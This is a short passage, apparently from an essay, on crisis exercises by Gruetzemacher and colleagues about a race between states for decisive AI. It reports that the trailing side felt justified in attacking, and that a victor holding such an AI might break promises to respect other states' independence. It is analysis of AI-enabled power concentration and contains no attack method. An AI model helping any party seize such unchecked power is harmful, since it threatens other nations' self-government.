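The exercises are more useful for showing how a crisis might unfold than for estimating how likely it is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that the side in second place tended to feel justified in attacking, because it saw the leader's AI as a threat to its existence. They came to think that a good outcome often requires the sides to agree in advance that the winner will let other states keep their independence and form of government. As with any promise by a rising power, the difficulty is that the winner could break its word once it had such an AI. They think that safeguards against this would require rivals to cooperate on their most sensitive technology to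 an unprecedented degree.
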